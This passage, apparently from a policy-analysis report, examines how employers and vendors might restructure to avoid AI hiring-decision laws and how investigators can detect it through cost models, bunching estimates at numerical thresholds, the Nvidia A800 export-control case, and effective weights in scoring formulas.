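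Dividing a system between organizations also makes it harder to say who is responsible. In Colorado, a company is not the developer of a covered tool if someone else builds its component into the tool without its actual knowledge, which gives component makers a reason not to ask how their components are used. Yew and colleagues cite Microsoft's similar argument under the GDPR that a school, not Microsoft, had to give students information about their data.

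Contract terms mostly protect providers. Colorado's exclusion for general-purpose chatbots fails if the provider bans their use in consequential decisions but its sales staff demonstrate the chatbot to recruitment departments. The exclusion is more likely to hold if the provider bans that use and never checks how customers use the chatbot. According to the Colorado General Assembly (2026) fiscal note on the bill, developers aren't liable when a deployer uses a tool in a way they did not intend, advertise or contract for. An employer that breaks the provider's terms by using the chatbot to rank applicants probably can't rely on the exclusion, because it plainly intends the chatbot for hiring decisions.

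### A precedent from medical software

American medical regulation has had an exemption based on human review since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law-firm note, distinguishes "device" software for supporting clinical decisions, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, from "non-device" software, which falls outside device regulation.

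FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains the four conditions for staying outside:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a lab result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
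4. It is intended to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition resembles California's test of human involvement, but it concerns only what the software makes possible, so software can stay outside the rule even if the doctor never opens the explanation. The FDA partly accounts for this by treating software for urgent decisions as failing the condition, because doctors would have no time to check the software's output and urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions.

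Small changes in design can move a product across the line, as some of the FDA's examples show:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA enforces them |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
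| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements |

The products on the left give a single recommendation, so they may not strictly meet the third condition. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules against them if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other conditions. Before this change, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, non-device software could offer only a list of treatments. A developer whose software had found one good answer therefore had a reason to pad the list with worse ones, though this is inferred from the incentive, not from a reported case.

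The FDA precedent shows that an exclusion can shape products. In the National Law Review, the law firm Katten advised developers who want to stay outside device regulation to design their software around the FDA's clarifications and to invest in labelling and interfaces that support independent judgement. A developer that follows this advice gives doctors something useful, so the precedent is not evidence of gaming. The FDA recommends a plain description of how the algorithm works, the data behind it, the results of clinical validation, and any inputs missing for the patient. Moving outside New York's law requires much less, because an employer can rewrite its weights without telling applicants or recruiters anything new.

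### Comparing the costs

A simple model shows when a deployer would save money by restructuring. It has three options:

- **Complying** costs C.
- **Restructuring** costs K, the price of the new arrangement, plus p × F, where p is the chance that the regulator rejects the arrangement and F is the resulting loss, including fines, legal fees and late compliance.
- **Ignoring the rule** costs q × F, where q is the chance of being caught.

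All of these costs should cover the same period, since an audit may recur every year while a restructuring is mostly a one-off. They are expected costs, meaning averages over many companies in the same position.

Suppose C is $100,000, K is $30,000, F is $200,000 and p is 0.1. Restructuring then costs $30,000 + 0.1 × $200,000 = $50,000, half as much as complying. If q is 0.01, ignoring the rule costs $2,000 and is the cheapest option. If q is 0.4, ignoring it costs $80,000, so restructuring is cheapest.

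Where hardly anyone checks compliance, a deployer therefore has no reason to spend $30,000 on a new arrangement, and an investigator should expect to find plain non-compliance rather than gaming. With these figures, restructuring is cheaper than ignoring the rule when q is above 0.25, and cheaper than complying when p is below 0.35.

So far p has stayed fixed, but it should rise with enforcement, because a regulator can't reject an arrangement it never examines. Let r be the chance that the regulator rejects an arrangement it has examined. A company that ignores the rule will nearly always lose if the regulator examines it, so q is roughly the chance of an examination, and p = q × r. The figures above, q = 0.4 and p = 0.1, imply that r is 0.25. That might describe a vague rule, under which most arrangements survive, while r might be 0.8 under a clearer rule.

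| Chance of examination (q) | Ignoring | Restructuring, vague rule (r = 0.25) | Restructuring, clear rule (r = 0.8) | Complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $2,000 | $30,500 | $31,600 | $100,000 |
| 0.4 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $94,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.6 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $126,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $190,000 | $100,000 |

Under the vague rule, complying is never the cheapest option, even if the regulator inspects every company. More inspections only move companies from ignoring the rule to restructuring around it. Under the clear rule, complying is cheapest once the chance of inspection reaches 0.6. But at 0.4, the clear rule makes ignoring it the cheapest option, because restructuring is now risky and inspections are still too rare to make complying cheaper.

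K can also be much lower than $30,000. If a vendor with 200 customers spends $300,000 redesigning its product to fall outside a rule, each customer's share is $1,500. Under the vague rule, restructuring then costs less than ignoring the law once the chance of examination exceeds 1 per cent. Gaming that vendors supply could therefore appear even where enforcement is very weak, and it would appear at many employers at once. An investigator who finds a suspicious arrangement at one employer should ask who else uses the same version of the software.

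F depends on the details of each law. Colorado's penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If a court counted each rejected applicant as a separate violation, ten applicants would be enough to reach the $200,000 in the example.

But until 2030 the Attorney General must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. According to the legislature's fiscal note, a company that does so faces no civil penalty, only a possible injunction. For a first offence, F is then little more than the cost of complying late. If that cost is still $100,000, ignoring the rule at q = 0.4 costs $40,000. Restructuring at p = 0.1 also costs $40,000, so it is no longer cheaper. With a full right to cure, waiting to be caught is always cheaper on paper than complying straight away.

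But a company can lose this right if the Attorney General shows that it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A memo that sets out the calculation above and recommends waiting would be good evidence that the company acted knowingly.

### Estimates of what complying costs

The most detailed estimates come from California. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* estimates that the ADMT rules will cost about $448 million over ten years and apply to 5,233 firms. That is about $86,000 per firm over the decade, fairly close to the invented C of $100,000.

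The 5,233 firms are 10 per cent of the businesses that the state's privacy law covers. The agency based that share on its own "knowledge and expertise" of how businesses use such tools. The share fell to 10 per cent after the agency narrowed its definition of ADMT, so most businesses were outside the final rules without having to change anything.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a typical business will pay between $6,058 and $65,312 at first and $20,431 a year after that. These amounts cover a package of privacy regulations, and cybersecurity audits make up 71 per cent of its cost, against 9 per cent for the ADMT rules. A business that takes its hiring software outside the definition of ADMT may still have to complete a cybersecurity audit, so C in the model should include only the costs that the move would avoid.

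Business groups think the agency's figures are too low. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), from the state's chamber of commerce, presented an analysis by Capitol Matrix Consulting, which argued that higher direct costs would reduce jobs and state revenue by at least twice as much as the agency had estimated. It also warned that discouraging even a small fraction of ADMT use could cost the state tens of billions of dollars a year. That last figure is a loss to the economy rather than a compliance cost, so it doesn't belong in C.

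CalChamber (2025) repeated the criticism the following February. But the analysis dealt with a broader draft, and the California Privacy Protection Agency later cut its estimate for the whole package from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, partly because the new version covered fewer businesses and required less of them, and partly because the agency changed an assumption about cybersecurity audits. The California Association of Realtors still objected to the narrower version. It wrote in a comment letter, which the agency published, that audits and risk assessments could cost each business more than "tens of thousands of dollars". The agency's own upper estimate for a typical business's initial costs is also in the tens of thousands, so the two sides may disagree less about the amount than about whether it is worth paying. None of these figures comes from a business that has had to meet the ADMT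 duties.

Two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act circulate widely: €400,000 for some systems, and 17 per cent. Yew and colleagues and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both take them from earlier studies. Both figures are upper limits, and the 17 per cent dates from 2021, three years before the EU passed the Act. Yew and colleagues treat the 17 per cent as an addition to development costs, which would be €170,000 on a €1 million project, while *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* treats it as a share of the system's total expense, which would be about €205,000 on the same project. Either way, the cost falls mainly on the developer. An employer that rents the software has fewer duties under the Act, so neither figure should be used as its C.

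The Californian average gives a rough idea of what honest redesign would save. Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applications a year and pays its recruiters $50 an hour. Ten extra minutes of human analysis per application would cost about $8,300 a year, or $83,000 over ten years, almost as much as the average firm's cost of complying. Ten seconds per application would cost about $140 a year. The employer would therefore save almost nothing by making its review real, but nearly the whole cost of complying with a review that was only a formality, if the regulator accepted it.

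### Why a deployer may comply anyway

The model counts a 10 per cent chance of losing $200,000 as a $20,000 cost. A small company may still prefer to pay a guaranteed $100,000, because if its arrangement fails, it will have spent $230,000 in total, which could put it out of business. The possible loss is larger in Europe. Yew and colleagues mention fines under the AI Act of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. Article 99 of the Act reserves that maximum for banned practices, but breaches of the high-risk duties can still lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent.

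Moving outside one law doesn't remove liability under others. ArentFox Schiff point out that deployers in Colorado remain exposed to claims under the state's anti-discrimination act. An employer that has avoided the rules on automated decisions and never tested its tool will struggle to defend it if a rejected applicant sues.

A company that hires in several places may also have done much of the compliance work already. California, for example, lets a business reuse a risk assessment prepared for another purpose if it meets California's requirements or is supplemented to meet them. Complying with one more law then costs well below the full C. But the company may have to restructure again for each law, since each sets a different threshold, and a new version of the software or a new set of rules can bring the tool back within a law's scope.

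There is little evidence that complying pays for itself, though it might. The California agency lists efficiencies, operational improvements and competitive advantage among the benefits to businesses, but says it cannot quantify them. Its headline benefit of $282 billion over ten years comes from avoided cybercrime, which it attributes to the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, not the ADMT rules.

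These reasons affect how much weight to give an accusation. An employer that already publishes an audit for New York and sends notices in California may save only a few thousand dollars by gaming Colorado's rule. An accuser would then need stronger evidence than a convenient change of policy.

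## Measuring bunching at a numerical cutoff

When a rule applies at a numerical cutoff and many deployers are subject to it, an investigator can look for avoidance across the whole group before accusing any one of them. The investigator estimates how many cases would have fallen near the cutoff without the rule and compares that with how many did. Economists call the estimated spread of cases without the rule the counterfactual distribution, and the surplus over that estimate on the favourable side of the cutoff the excess mass.

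Researchers measure bunching by fitting a curve, rather than by eye as in the opening section. Lu, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting*, credit Saez (2010) and Chetty and colleagues (2011) with developing the method for kinks, and Kleven and Waseem with extending it to notches.

### The procedure step by step

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, a draft of a paper they published in 2013, studied income tax in Pakistan. People there who crossed into a higher bracket paid the higher rate on all of their income, so each bracket began with a notch. The procedure has six steps:

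1. Sort the cases into narrow bins of equal width, with the cutoff on the border between two bins, and count the cases in each.
2. Mark off a window around the cutoff that is wide enough to hold both the pile-up below it and the gap above it.
3. Fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts outside the window.
4. Extend the curve across the window. This is the counterfactual distribution.
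5. Subtract the curve from the actual counts to get the excess mass below the cutoff and the missing mass above it.
6. Repeat the estimate many times on randomly altered data to find the margin of error.

A single regression does the work of steps 3 and 4:

Nⱼ = β₀ + β₁zⱼ + β₂zⱼ² + … + βₚzⱼᵖ + Σₖ γₖDₖⱼ + εⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of cases in bin j, and zⱼ is the bin's position on the running variable, such as revenue. The β terms make up a polynomial of degree p. Dₖⱼ equals 1 if bin j is the excluded bin k and 0 otherwise, so each bin in the excluded window has its own γ and doesn't affect the fitted polynomial. εⱼ is the error. The counterfactual count, N̂ⱼ, is the value of the fitted polynomial alone.

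The excess mass B is the sum of Nⱼ − N̂ⱼ over the window's bins below the cutoff. The missing mass H is the sum of N̂ⱼ − Nⱼ over the window's bins above it. At a notch, the cases that pile up below the cutoff have come from above it, so B should equal H unless some cases have left the data. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) describes how Kleven and Waseem use this condition to set the window's upper edge, raising it until H equals B. The condition doesn't apply to kinks, because everyone above a kink has a reason to cut back a little, which shifts the whole upper part of the distribution.

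Step 6 is a bootstrap. The computer randomly draws from the errors left over from the fit, adds them to the fitted curve to make a new set of counts, and estimates B again. After a few hundred rounds, the spread of these estimates gives the standard error.

### A made-up example in California

Suppose an investigator has the revenues of firms near California's threshold of roughly $28 million. All the firm counts here are invented.

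| Revenue ($ million) | Firms expected from the curve | Actual firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 | 106 | 105 | −1 |
| 26–27 | 103 | 104 | +1 |
| 27–28 | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| 28–29 | 97 | 62 | −35 |
| 29–30 | 94 | 77 | −17 |
| 30–31 | 91 | 83 | −8 |
| 31–32 | 88 | 89 | +1 |

The window runs from $27 million to $31 million. The last bin below the threshold has 160 firms where the curve predicts 100, so the excess mass is 60. Above the threshold, 35, 17 and 8 firms are missing, also a total of 60. If only 20 were missing, the investigator would have to doubt the curve or explain where the other 40 came from. If the bootstrap gave a standard error of 15, the 95 per cent range for the excess would be about 31 to 89 firms, well above zero.

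Dividing the excess by the expected density, 100 firms per $1 million, gives an average shift of $0.6 million. If all firms were alike, every firm that would otherwise have earned between $28.0 million and $28.6 million would have moved below the cutoff, and none would have come from higher up. In practice, some firms would give up $3 million in revenue to stay below the cutoff and others would give up nothing. The $0.6 million is the average across all firms, including those that never move.

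As in the opening example, some firms stay just above the line although moving below it would be more profitable. Suppose the law costs $20,000 a year and a firm keeps 10 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. A firm with revenue of $28.1 million then earns $10,000 more than it would at $28.0 million, but pays $20,000 to comply. Any firm between $28.0 million and $28.2 million would be better off at $28.0 million, so Kleven and Waseem call this range strictly dominated. If the curve predicts 20 firms there and 10 remain, half the firms are not responding, perhaps because they don't know the rule or can't control their revenue closely enough. If all of them had responded, the excess might have been 120.

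In Pakistan, about 90 per cent of wage earners and 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed in these strips did not respond. Kleven and Waseem concluded that without such frictions bunching would have been ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed. Bunching can therefore be small even when the incentive is strong.

California's revenue threshold has applied to the state's whole privacy law since 2020, so firms may have been bunching just below it for years for reasons unrelated to automated decisions. The ADMT rules could explain only an increase in bunching that began once firms expected them. The analysis should also exclude firms that the law covers regardless of revenue, because they gain nothing by keeping it down. Private companies rarely publish their revenue, so the analysis would probably need tax records.

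### Testing only for a jump

If an investigator only needs to know whether the number of cases jumps at the cutoff, a density test can answer that without a counterfactual for the whole window. McCrary's 2008 test counts cases in fine bins, fits a separate smooth line to each side, and compares the lines' heights at the cutoff. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma's 2020 version instead fits curves to the running total of cases and estimates the density from their slope. It uses no bins, so the result can't depend on bin width.

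In the Californian figures, 222 firms are within $1 million of the threshold. By a rough calculation from the curve, about 113 of them should be below it, with a standard deviation of 7 or 8. The actual number is 160, which is over six standard deviations more than expected.

Density tests suit cases where firms control the running variable precisely and the investigator only wants to know whether firms bunched. They work less well when noise has blurred the pile-up, because the count may then slope down across the cutoff without a jump. They also don't measure how many firms moved, since the jump in the example is enlarged by both the 60 extra firms below the cutoff and the 35 missing just above it.

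Differences in the size of the jump between groups can still be informative. Tokdar and colleagues ran the newer test on their shareholder votes and used a regression to explain where the jump was largest. It was larger at big firms, at firms that few financial analysts followed, and for proposals that a leading voting adviser had told shareholders to reject. An investigator could similarly check whether the jump is largest among the deployers for whom an audit would cost the most. If it isn't, avoidance is a less convincing explanation.

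### Two studies of US securities rules

Two studies have used bunching to examine a threshold in US securities law. They cover listed companies, so they are only an analogy for AI deployments, but they show what the method can and can't establish.

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required an outside auditor to vouch for a company's internal financial controls. Companies never had to comply with this requirement if their public float, the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold, was below $75 million. Dharmapala collected public float figures from companies' annual filings for 1993 to 2015, sorted the values between $50 million and $150 million into $1 million bins, and fitted a fifth-order polynomial to the bin counts, leaving out the range from $66 million to $83 million.

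Before the Act there was no detectable bunching at $75 million. From 2003 to 2015 there were 1,272 observations (each one firm in one year) between $66 million and $75 million, compared with the 1,121 predicted by the curve. The excess of 151 implies that firms cut their float by up to $1.2 million to stay below the line, which Dharmapala calls relatively modest. Of the 151, 146 date from 2003 to 2009. The excess in later years was 5, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an excess above 44.

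Dharmapala's data are consistent with several explanations for the fading. Auditors and lawyers may have learned to do the work more cheaply. Firms that were especially keen to stay small may have eventually outgrown the threshold. Or firms may have stayed below it at first because they feared the rules would get stricter, and later became less worried.

An earlier version of the study, Dharmapala (2016), *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, found 257 excess observations and a shift of $1.7 million. It inferred, with further assumptions, that complying cost a firm about $4 million to $6 million, and reported that the bunching seemed to last until the end of the period. The December 2022 revision leaves out firms that had already crossed the $75 million threshold, since they normally stayed under the stricter rules until their float fell below $50 million and so had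 little reason to stay just under $75 million. It also drops the cost estimate and warns that the amount of bunching doesn't reveal the cost of compliance, because nobody can observe what it costs a firm to hold its float down. Few firms may bunch because complying is cheap or because avoiding the rules is expensive.

The same problem would arise in California, where the same histogram could result from very different compliance costs. Suppose the marginal firm, the one that only just finds it worthwhile to move, lowers its revenue by $0.6 million. If it does so by turning away customers and its profit margin is 10 per cent, it loses $60,000 in profit, so complying must cost it about that much. If it instead sends some December invoices in January, avoiding the rule might cost it $2,000, and complying might cost about the same.

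Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021) estimate the cost of compliance in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*. They used public floats from 1994 to 2018 and three thresholds that triggered different rules: $25 million from 1992, $75 million from 2002 and $700 million from 2012. Their counterfactual was the years when a threshold didn't apply. They found significant bunching at all three thresholds while the rules were in force, and none in other years or at arbitrary amounts where no rule applied.

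To convert bunching into a dollar cost, Ewens and colleagues assumed that firms lower their float by replacing shares with debt, and they took the cost of carrying too much debt from earlier research. They concluded that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1 per cent of its market value. Removing all these costs would have reversed only 7.4 per cent of the fall in the likelihood that a private firm goes public.

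The 4.1 per cent estimate is reliable only if the assumption about debt holds. Ewens and colleagues found that firms near the thresholds mainly substituted debt for equity, without changing insider ownership. But the accounting studies that Dharmapala reviews found firms buying back shares from outsiders, releasing bad news in the quarter when the float is measured, and counting more shareholders as insiders. If a firm can get below the threshold just by relabelling a shareholder, avoidance costs little, and the same amount of bunching implies a much lower cost of compliance. The bunching is much firmer evidence of avoidance than any dollar figure derived from it.

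### Pile-ups with another cause

Lawmakers tend to set cutoffs at round numbers, and people tend to choose round numbers anyway, so bunching at a cutoff may have nothing to do with the rule. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019) found considerable bunching at round hourly wages even in administrative records, where it can't come from people rounding their survey answers.

A heap of firms exactly at the threshold can look like avoidance or hide it, depending on the law's wording. California covers firms whose revenue is *above* the threshold, so firms that report exactly the threshold are not covered, and a heap of them would look like avoidance. The made-up law in the opening section covered anyone who screened 10,000 people or more, so a heap at exactly 10,000 would be on the covered side and could hide real avoidance.

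One way to separate gaming from ordinary clustering at round numbers is to measure the heaps at round numbers where no rule applies, then subtract a heap of that size from the one at the cutoff. Another is to check whether the bunching changes when the rule does. When Pakistan let wage earners choose an alternative tax schedule in 2008, which in effect removed their notches, both the bunching and the gaps at the old cutoffs disappeared. California's inflation adjustments also help, because they moved the threshold for 2025 to $26.625 million, a figure at which few firms would cluster out of habit.

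Bunching at a cutoff can also come from another rule that uses the same number. St.Clair (2016), in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Regulatory Thresholds*, studied charities in New York, which needed an independent accountant's review of their accounts above $100,000 in revenue and a full audit above $250,000. The federal tax authority also used $100,000 to decide who had to file a longer form, until it began changing its thresholds in 2008, so St.Clair examined that cutoff only from 2008 onwards. The study also compared New York's charities with those in other states, where a liking for round numbers should be just as strong but New York's audit rules don't apply. Charities near the two cutoffs reported about $1,300 and $1,400 less revenue than expected.

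### Reported and real changes

St.Clair can't say whether the charities raised less money or failed to report some of it. Researchers can't tell from an ordinary bunching study either, because it has only the reported number. They need a second record, like the payroll files in the French study.

Kleven and Waseem had such a record for wage earners, because employers separately report the wages they pay. They compared bunching in taxable income with bunching in employer-reported wages and estimated that about two-thirds of the response was a real change in earnings. For a rule based on the number of people screened, the obvious second record is the software vendor's usage log, or its invoices if it charges by the applicant. An employer that declares 9,900 applicants but pays for 14,000 may be underreporting.

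### How far the answer depends on the curve

The hardest objection is that the excess mass depends on an assumption about the curve's shape, because nobody can observe how many firms would have been in the window without the rule. If 130 of the 160 firms in the last Californian bin would have been there anyway, and correspondingly fewer just above it, then only 30 firms moved, but the data would look the same.

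Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, proves a formal version of this for kinks, showing that two populations that respond with different strength can produce exactly the same observed distribution. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues had shown in 2021 that researchers can't infer how strongly people respond to tax, even from the complete distribution of taxable income, unless they restrict the shape of the counterfactual. Bertanha and colleagues, in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021), give an example with a blurred pile-up in which the polynomial fits perfectly but still gets both the excess mass and the counterfactual wrong.

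This objection threatens estimates of the response's size more than evidence that it exists. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) points out that bunching is compelling evidence of *some* response as long as the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. That assumption is enough to show that firms are avoiding a rule, but estimating how many firms are doing so, or how far they moved, requires stronger ones.

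The easiest way to check a bunching estimate is to change the polynomial, the bin width and the window and see whether the estimate stays about the same. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, more flexible methods should give similar estimates if the smoothness assumption is right.

Reporting the excess as a range is more honest than giving a single figure. The bin before the last Californian one has 104 firms. If neighbouring bins would differ by no more than 10 firms without the rule, the last Californian bin would have held between 94 and 114, which puts the excess between 46 and 66. A reader who thinks 10 is too strict can recalculate the range with another number.

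The best remedy, where the data exist, is to replace the extrapolated curve with a real distribution from before the rule or from somewhere it doesn't apply. Dharmapala tried this because the original curve had left an unexplained gap between the 151 excess observations below the threshold and the 56 missing above it. With the pre-2003 distribution as a guide, both figures came to about 107. Dharmapala scaled the old distribution down until the two agreed, so the match is only limited reassurance. But the excess was still statistically significant and smaller than before, which supports the view that the bunching was modest.

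### Noisy data

Firms often can't control their size exactly. A bank's assets change whenever customers deposit or withdraw money, so a bank that wants to stay under $10 billion, where stricter US rules begin, may end up slightly above or below it. In the 2016 version of his paper, Dharmapala found more bunching between $69 million and $71 million than right below the $75 million cutoff, and suggested that firms were leaving a buffer in case their share price rose.

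Alvero (2022), in *Three Essays in Financial Economics*, explains that the standard method tends to underestimate bunching when noise scatters bunchers around the cutoff. A narrow window misses the scattered bunchers, while a wide one includes some of the gap above the cutoff, which cancels out part of the pile-up. Small samples make the problem worse. From 2010 to 2017 there were only about 400 quarterly observations of US banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, so the shape of the histogram changed with the width of the bins.

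Alvero's remedy is to work with the cumulative distribution, the running total of firms up to each size. When firms move down, the running total rises too early and forms a bulge above its normal course. If A is the area of the bulge and f₀ is the expected density at the cutoff, the furthest distance that firms move is:

Δ = √(2A / f₀)

The area of the bulge is the total distance the firms have moved. In the Californian example, if every firm between $28.0 million and $28.6 million dropped to the cutoff, 60 firms would move an average of $0.3 million, for a total of $18 million. With a density of 100 firms per $1 million, the formula gives √(2 × 18/100), or $0.6 million. Noise that pushes firms up as often as down leaves the total unchanged, so it doesn't distort the answer. In Alvero's simulations, the standard estimate was too low when the data were noisy, while this estimate stayed accurate.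 It still depends on a counterfactual curve and can be wrong if that curve is wrong.

### Firms missing far above the cutoff

The standard method also assumes that the rule affects only firms near the cutoff. This assumption can be badly wrong when a rule has been in place for a long time. From 1973 to 2009, Finnish firms paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher if their annual capital depreciation (the yearly loss in value of their equipment and buildings) exceeded a fixed amount, which was €50,500 in the later years. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, found 18 per cent fewer firms above the cutoff than there would have been without it. The shortfall extended to firms whose depreciation was more than eight times the cutoff.

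These large firms were paying the tax. There were fewer of them than expected because the threshold had held back smaller firms' growth years earlier, and a firm that puts off growing this year starts next year from a lower base.

A simple version of their model shows how the shortfall builds up. Suppose that each year 1 in 100 small firms grows past the cutoff and 10 in 100 large firms shrink back below it. In the long run, about 9.1 per cent of firms will be large. If the rule deters 18 per cent of the firms that are about to grow past the cutoff, that share settles at about 7.6 per cent. This means 17 per cent fewer large firms, and the shortfall appears at every size above the cutoff.

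The bins above the window are supposed to show the distribution without the rule, but they have lost firms too, so the curve runs too low and the missing mass looks too small. Jysmä and colleagues therefore looked at growth instead of size. They compared the growth of firms approaching the cutoff with that of smaller firms that had no reason to hold back, and estimated that 18 per cent of the firms that would have crossed the cutoff did not. From this estimate and the 2005–2007 data alone, they calculated the distribution expected without the tax. It closely matched the actual distribution in 2011–2013, after the government had abolished the threshold.

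That check makes the study unusually convincing, but the effect took decades to build up. A new rule on automated decisions will not have emptied the upper end of the distribution in its first year or two, so the ordinary method should be adequate for early studies. California's revenue threshold has applied since 2020, long enough that it may have kept some firms from growing, so researchers there should follow individual firms from year to year if the data allow it.

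### Chips and training compute

All of these methods need hundreds of cases, preferably thousands. There are too few cases for the best-known numerical limits in AI law, the EU's 10²⁵ training operations and the 10²⁶ in California's 2025 law on frontier models. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified only a little over 30 publicly announced models above the EU's limit. Developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. An estimate that could be off by a factor of two can't show whether a model near the limit is above or below it.

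Suppose, optimistically, that exact figures exist for 12 models between half the EU's limit and twice the limit, and that 9 of them are below it. This would be weak evidence of gaming. If each model were equally likely to be on either side of the limit, 9 or more would fall below it about 7 per cent of the time. Smaller models are also usually more common than larger ones, so we would expect a majority below the limit even without gaming.

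The usual margins of error are unreliable with so few cases. Huang shows that when a sample happens to contain no bunchers, the standard confidence interval shrinks to a single point at zero, implying certainty that nobody responded. If the expected number of bunchers is two, this happens about 14 per cent of the time, so a supposed 95 per cent interval contains the true value at most about 86 per cent of the time. Huang instead uses exact probabilities for small counts. The resulting intervals are reliable but can be so wide that they exclude very little. His proofs concern kinks with exact bunching, but a sample with no bunchers would cause the same problem at a notch.

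With so few products, it is more useful to examine each one. The clearest documented case is Nvidia's A800 chip. In October 2022 the US government began to require a licence to export certain AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that reached two thresholds, one for computing performance and one of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia told Reuters that November that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control".

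No histogram is needed to see that the A800 was a response to the rule, because it differs from the pre-rule chip on the regulated feature and there is a statement from the company. It is harder to say whether this was gaming or honest redesign, because slower connections do make it harder to train a large model on thousands of chips. Nvidia made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, called the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model, which was competitive with leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s. The slower connections had evidently not prevented the kind of training that the rule was meant to hinder, which supports calling it gaming, although Nvidia had acted openly and within the law. In October 2023, before DeepSeek's report, the US government had dropped the test of connection speed and brought both chips under the licence requirement.

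## Building a measure when the trigger is a phrase

Nvidia's change to its chip was easy to spot because the export rule specified a connection speed and both chips had published speeds. Rules on automated decisions usually rely on phrases such as "significant effect" or "substantial assistance", so an investigator has no running variable to plot.

When a law's trigger is a phrase, the investigator can sometimes build a measure from a quantity that the law's wording implies or from an official questionnaire that gives each system a score. Otherwise, the investigator can compare what deployers did before and after the law took effect instead of looking for a pile-up.

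### The weights in a hiring formula

New York's rule comes close to specifying a quantity. Under one of its tests, the law covers a software score that is "weighted more than any other criterion in the set". Suppose an employer adds up a software score and three other ratings. If the software score has a weight of 40% and the others have 20% each, the law applies. If all four have 25%, the software score only ties with the others, so the law doesn't apply under this test.

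The running variable here is the software's weight minus the largest other weight. It is 20 points in the first formula and zero in the second, and the rule covers anything above zero. A regulator could collect formulas from several hundred employers, count those at or just below zero, and estimate the excess. But many employers would choose equal weights even without the rule, because that is the simplest formula to write. The regulator would have to compare the share of formulas at zero with the share before the rule, or with the share among the same employers' formulas for jobs outside the city.

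Nobody seems to have collected such data, and employers don't usually publish their formulas. The city released its final rule on 6 April 2023, and within two weeks the lawyers Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) pointed out in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that the definition "appears to permit" employers to skip the audit if a tool's output falls outside the listed situations. Employers could therefore have known about this opening, but the article doesn't show whether they used it.

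Colorado's drafts suggest other things to count. One factor in Standard 1 is whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the tool's output. Many hiring systems log which files a recruiter opens, so an investigator could calculate the share of decisions in which the recruiter opened the CV first. Standard 2 is harder to measure because one of its factors, in the Colorado Department of Law's August notice, is whether the output played a "significantly smaller role" than other information, which no log records.

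### Stated weight and effective weight

Because a criterion's influence depends on how much applicants' marks vary as well as on its stated weight, an investigator needs to measure that variation. The usual measure is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. Its square is the variance. If the criteria are independent, meaning that a high mark on one doesn't make a high mark on another more likely, criterion i supplies this share of the variance in the total:

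shareᵢ = wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)

Here w is a criterion's weight and σ its standard deviation. In a made-up example, the software score has a standard deviation of 20 and the other three criteria each have one of 5. The weights are equal, so they cancel out, and the software's share is 20² / (20² + 5² + 5² + 5²) = 400/475, or 84 per cent, compared with its stated weight of 25 per cent.

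Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, their marks follow bell curves, and the 200 with the highest totals get interviews. About 155 of those 200 would also be among the top 200 on the software score alone. If the software really supplied a quarter of the variance, the figure would be about 87. If the software had no influence, the figure would be about 40.

With the same standard deviations, changing the weights has less effect than the policy document suggests:

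| Software's weight | Weight of each other criterion | Covered on the weight test? | Software's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | Yes | 96% |
| 25% | 25% | No | 84% |
| 10% | 30% | No | 37% |
| 7.7% | 30.8% | No | 25% |

Even at a stated weight of 10 per cent, the software has more influence than any other criterion, since each of the other three accounts for 21 per cent of the variance. To make all four equally influential, the employer would have to cut the software's weight to 7.7 per cent or rescale the marks so that they all vary equally.

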